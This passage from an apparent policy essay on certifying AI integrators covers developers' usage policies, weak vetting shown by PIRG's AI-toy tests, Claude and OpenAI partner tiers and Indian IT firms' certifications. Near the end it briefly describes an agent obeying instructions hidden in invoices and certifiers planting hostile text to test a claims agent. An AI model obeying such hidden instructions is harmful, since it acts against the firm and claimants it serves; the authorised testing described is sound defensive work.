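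Integrators sometimes have to change models with little warning. In 2026, Anthropic reported that the US government had issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An integrator that relied on either would have needed a replacement quickly. With a test file and clear pass marks, it could have compared the alternatives within days.

The speed of AI development strengthens the case for process certification, provided that appraisers look at recent evidence. An appraiser could pick the last two model updates and ask for the test results, a record of the decision to switch and the name of the person who approved it. The lowest level of certification should also require re-testing after each model update. If only higher levels required it, an integrator could spend its first two years on planning and documentation while six untested versions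 reached its customers.

### What model developers can demand

Indian exporters answered mainly to their clients. An integrator also answers to its model's developer, which can cut off its access. Almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These three companies could require most integrators to get a safety certificate, much as defence contractors pass security requirements to their subcontractors. No buyer of Indian software could set requirements for so many exporters.

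Developers already use this power to set rules for how firms use their models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit firms from automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as insurance, credit and employment. Firms that break the rules may lose access. Anthropic, whose current policy ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, may also slow or suspend a firm's service.

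Developers can also change their rules much faster than a standards body can. In 2025 Anthropic applied its high-risk requirements only when a model's output went to consumers, not in dealings between businesses. The current policy applies to anyone who uses Claude for such recommendations, so it covers the claims agent, which probably falls outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category.

Neither company asks for a safety certificate in its usage policy, and model developers mostly act after something has gone wrong. OpenAI used to review applications before launch. According to its policy change log, it stopped making application developers wait for approval in October 2022. Two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their applications and said it would instead monitor for violations with automated and manual methods. In the Kumma case, OPB reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy after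 PIRG published its findings.

PIRG later tested how easily a toymaker could get access to AI models. According to Futurism's *Model Behavior*, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and required little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked how the testers would use its models and whether their product was for minors. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that PIRG still managed to use Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's platforms to build a chatbot that acted like a children's teddy bear. The test shows that the initial checks were weak, but not necessarily that later monitoring is weak, because the developers might have noticed a real toy once thousands of children were using it.

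Developers vet firms more carefully in a few areas. OpenAI requires prior approval for national security uses and for companies that resell direct access to its models. Anthropic verifies some cybersecurity and life sciences users who want it to adjust its safeguards. A developer could extend this approach to toys or insurance and accept a safety certificate as part of the evidence.

### Partner programmes and Indian IT firms

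Developers have also created their own tiers for firms that help customers adopt AI. The table lists the minimum requirements from Anthropic's *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026).

| Tier | Staff with a Claude certificate | Customers using Claude in production | Published customer stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Preferred | 100 | 15 | 3 |
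| Global Premier | 1,000 | 100, across at least three regions | 15 |

Firms in the top tier also need a joint business plan with Anthropic. OpenAI has three tiers too, and judges partners on sales, technical capability, joint selling and deployment experience. Neither company's criteria include safety certificates, incident records or safety test results. The claims firm has 200 employees, too few to reach Anthropic's top tier however safe its agent is.

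The closest thing to a safety requirement is in the exams for individual staff. Anthropic's *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work* describes supervised exams with identity checks, and the most advanced one covers governance and evaluation. Firms would find it harder to get away with coaching staff or inventing levels under this system than they did under the CMM. But an exam tests what a person knows, and an engineer who knows how to test an agent may work for a firm that gives her no time to do it.

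The Indian firms that once earned CMM levels are now earning these credentials. TCS, Infosys and Wipro have each committed to 10,000 Claude certifications. Persistent, another Indian IT firm, expects more than 3,000 by the end of 2026. TCS is also in OpenAI's top partner tier, according to OpenAI's *Tata Consultancy Services (TCS)*, and OpenAI names HCLTech as another Indian partner.

Some of this work could affect people who never deal with an IT firm directly. TCS plans to sell insurers a Claude-based service for processing claims and to sell banks one that advises on lending. Anthropic's announcement of the TCS partnership emphasises accuracy and auditability but does not make a safety certificate a condition. When it announced its partnership with Infosys, Anthropic said there was a "big gap" between a model that works in a demonstration and one that works in a regulated industry, and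 that closing it takes knowledge of the industry.

AI developers can spread a credential quickly through their partner programmes. More than 40,000 firms applied to join Anthropic's network in about three months, and more than 36,000 consultants at over 1,300 organisations have since earned certificates. If Anthropic added a safety requirement to each tier, thousands of firms would have a commercial reason to meet it. Anthropic also checks partners' standing every quarter and counts only certified staff who have used Claude in the past 90 days. CMM levels, by contrast, originally did not expire.

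Developers have a conflict of interest, however, because they earn more when integrators sell more, and their partner tiers reward those sales. If one developer required an expensive safety appraisal, some integrators would move to a rival. Staufer and colleagues found that nine of the 30 agents already let customers choose between models from different companies, which makes switching easier. A requirement for partners would also miss firms like FoloToy, which can get a model without joining any partner programme. To reach them, developers would have to make the appraisal a condition of using their models, at least for products that could seriously harm people.

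An AI developer could check on certified firms by monitoring how they use its model, which no CMM appraiser could do. It might notice, for example, that an agent keeps obeying instructions hidden in invoices. But it would not see whether a claims firm's reviewers read claim refusals before approving them, so an outside examiner would still need to check practices like that.

That examiner may need the developer's permission. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" of its services, and Anthropic prohibits attempts to get around its safeguards without its permission, for example with hidden instructions. A certifier that wants to plant hostile text in the claims agent's invoices should therefore get permission from the model's developer as well as from the claims firm. Developers could make this easier by giving recognised certifiers standing permission to run such tests.
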